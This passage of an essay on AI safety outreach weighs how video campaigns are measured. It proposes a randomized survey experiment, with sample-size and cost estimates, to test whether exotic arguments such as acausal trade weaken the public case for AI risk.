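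The same creator then argued, in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, that counting what viewers do would be better. His example was a video by a small channel, Siliconversations, that was entirely about emailing politicians, which takes 17 seconds with an online tool. It had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. A Rational Animations video made with ControlAI had 1.4 million views, but after talking to people at both organisations, he believed it had led to far fewer emails. That would be less than one for every 700 views. Some viewers may have sent several emails, and the channels have different audiences, but a gap this large suggests that asking viewers directly matters a great deal.

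The right measure for a campaign that wants to recruit researchers is how many it recruits, not minutes or emails. Three people told Abramovitch that they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. If the videos recruited only those three, each cost about $330,000, but Abramovitch had asked only about 50 people, so the cost per recruit may be far lower.

### Estimating spillover

Spillover depends on how many people see the other material and how much it affects each of them. Suppose a campaign presents the simple case to 100,000 people, who raise their estimates of the risk by an average of 1.3 points, as people did in AI Impacts' main poll. If one person in 100 later reads an essay on acausal trade and lowers their estimate by 10 points, the average falls by only 0.1 points. But if a mocking headline reaches half the audience and those people each lower their estimate by 2.6 points,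 the average falls by 1.3 points, which cancels the campaign's gain.

Web traffic and press coverage can show how many people see an essay, but measuring its effect on each reader requires an experiment, and nobody appears to have done one that settles the dispute. Hoes and Gilardi came closest. They tested whether extinction headlines distract people from present harms, and also asked about signing a petition for responsible AI and about belief in falsehoods unrelated to AI. But their headlines contained no exotic arguments. Field surveyed AI researchers, but each read only one passage, so their answers can't show how one argument affects a reader's response to another.

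*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is a useful model for testing a message. The researchers asked Americans about AI before and after giving them a packet of articles to read, and analysed 815 people's answers. Describing AI in human terms, as something that thinks and decides, made little or no difference to readers' views. A separate packet warned of catastrophe, and the 97 people who read it became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The results on losing control of AI were inconclusive. People's views on at least some questions can therefore change measurably in one sitting.

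### The experiment the dispute needs

Researchers could randomly assign people to four groups:

| Group | First session | A few days later, by the same author |
|---|---|---|
| Simple case alone | The simple case and a neutral article | Another neutral article |
| Difficult but relevant | The simple case and an explanation of instrumental convergence | A neutral article |
| Exotic at once | The simple case and an essay on acausal trade | A neutral article |
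| Exotic later | The simple case and a neutral article | An essay on acausal trade |

The neutral articles, perhaps on the history of computing, give everyone about the same amount to read. Researchers should use a real author who has written on all these subjects, so they don't have to deceive anyone.

Participants would estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe before they read anything, after the second session and again a month later. On the last two occasions they would also rate their trust in the author and have the chance to send a real email to a politician. Whether they send the email is a better measure than whether they say they would, because saying so takes no effort.

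If acausal trade weakens the simple case when people read the two together, the "exotic at once" group should end up less worried than people who read only the simple case. If instrumental convergence lowers worry just as much, the cause is probably the difficulty of the added material rather than its strangeness. The "exotic later" group tests the situation that campaigners fear most, in which someone accepts the simple case and then learns what else its author believes. If trust falls in that group but belief in the risk doesn't, people can apparently distrust the author and still accept the argument. Researchers could repeat the experiment with an essay on machine consciousness.

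Researchers should keep people who fail a comprehension test in the sample. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 7 out of 9, which was reasonable when their main packets were similar. But many people would fail a test on acausal trade, and confused readers may be the most likely to dismiss the writer. Excluding them could hide the effect the experiment is meant to find.

### How many people it would take

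A common rule for comparing two groups is

n ≈ 16 × σ² / d²

where n is the number of people in each group, σ is the standard deviation (how widely the answers vary) and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 16 gives researchers an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

Take d as 1.3 points, since an essay that lowered belief by that much would cancel the benefit of a typical argument. If people's estimates of the risk have a standard deviation of 25 points, each group needs

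16 × 25² / 1.3² ≈ 5,900 people

Researchers can manage with fewer if they compare how much each person changes, because this removes most of the variation between optimists and pessimists. If the changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, each group needs

16 × 10² / 1.3² ≈ 950 people

Even with the smaller standard deviation, AI Impacts' groups of about 45 could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points.

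Asking people the same question twice might make them stick to their first answer or guess what the researchers want. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, tested this in six studies and found that asking twice made estimates much more precise, with little or no bias. *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments* cautions that all six used convenience samples, which included many practised survey-takers who may not respond as other people do.

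The figure of 950 is probably also too low for the follow-up. It assumes that changes in people's answers have a standard deviation of only 10 points. If the answers themselves have a standard deviation of 25 points both times, the two sets must have a correlation of 0.92. That is plausible within an hour, since most people in AI Impacts' poll didn't change their estimate at all. But over a month, people forget what they said and read other news. If the correlation fell to 0.7, each group would need about 3,550 people, plus extra to replace dropouts.

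The other outcomes need their own sample-size calculations. Participants can't rate their trust in an author they have never heard of, so researchers have no earlier rating to compare with the later one. With 950 people per group and a standard deviation of 25 points, they could detect a fall in trust of about 3 points out of 100. To detect a fall from 10% to 8% in the share who send an email, they would need about 3,300 people per group.

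A large organisation could afford this. Hou and colleagues paid participants $16.50 each for a task that took 38 minutes on average, or about $26 an hour. At that rate, half an hour spread over three sessions would cost $13 a person. Four groups of 950 would cost about $50,000, and four groups of 3,550 about $185,000, not counting fees and staff. MIRI expected to spend about $3.2 million on outreach in 2026.

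Researchers should also say beforehand which comparison matters most. With three outcomes, two rounds of questions and several pairs of groups, some differences will look significant by chance. Hoes and Gilardi, who registered 69 hypotheses in advance, had to correct for this. For the dispute over speculative arguments, the most important comparison is probably between people who read the simple case alone and people who later saw the exotic essay too, based on their belief after a month.

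### What a survey would miss

An author's reputation builds up over years from hundreds of articles, jokes and other people's opinions. Study participants who see two or three texts by a stranger don't know any of that history. They also read whatever the researchers give them, whereas most people who hear of an odd essay never open it.

Opponents will also reply to a campaign. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, a review of earlier research, found that evidence that a policy doesn't work lowers support about as much as evidence that it works raises it. According to the review, existing studies can't show what happens when people hear competing messages in everyday life. Researchers could have some participants read a hostile summary of the essay instead of the essay, but they couldn't reproduce months of attacks.

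Some effects don't depend on public opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's findings about individuals leave open whether talk of existential risk changes what institutions fund or what regulators pay attention to. An exotic essay could similarly have no effect on public opinion but convince one important official that the field isn't serious.

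The experiment also could not measure the benefit of recruiting specialists. If one reader in 10,000 takes up AI safety research because of an essay on decision theory, a group of 950 has about a 9% chance of including such a person. That person would probably need years to change career. Researchers could learn more by asking people who joined the field, and people who decided against joining, what they had read.
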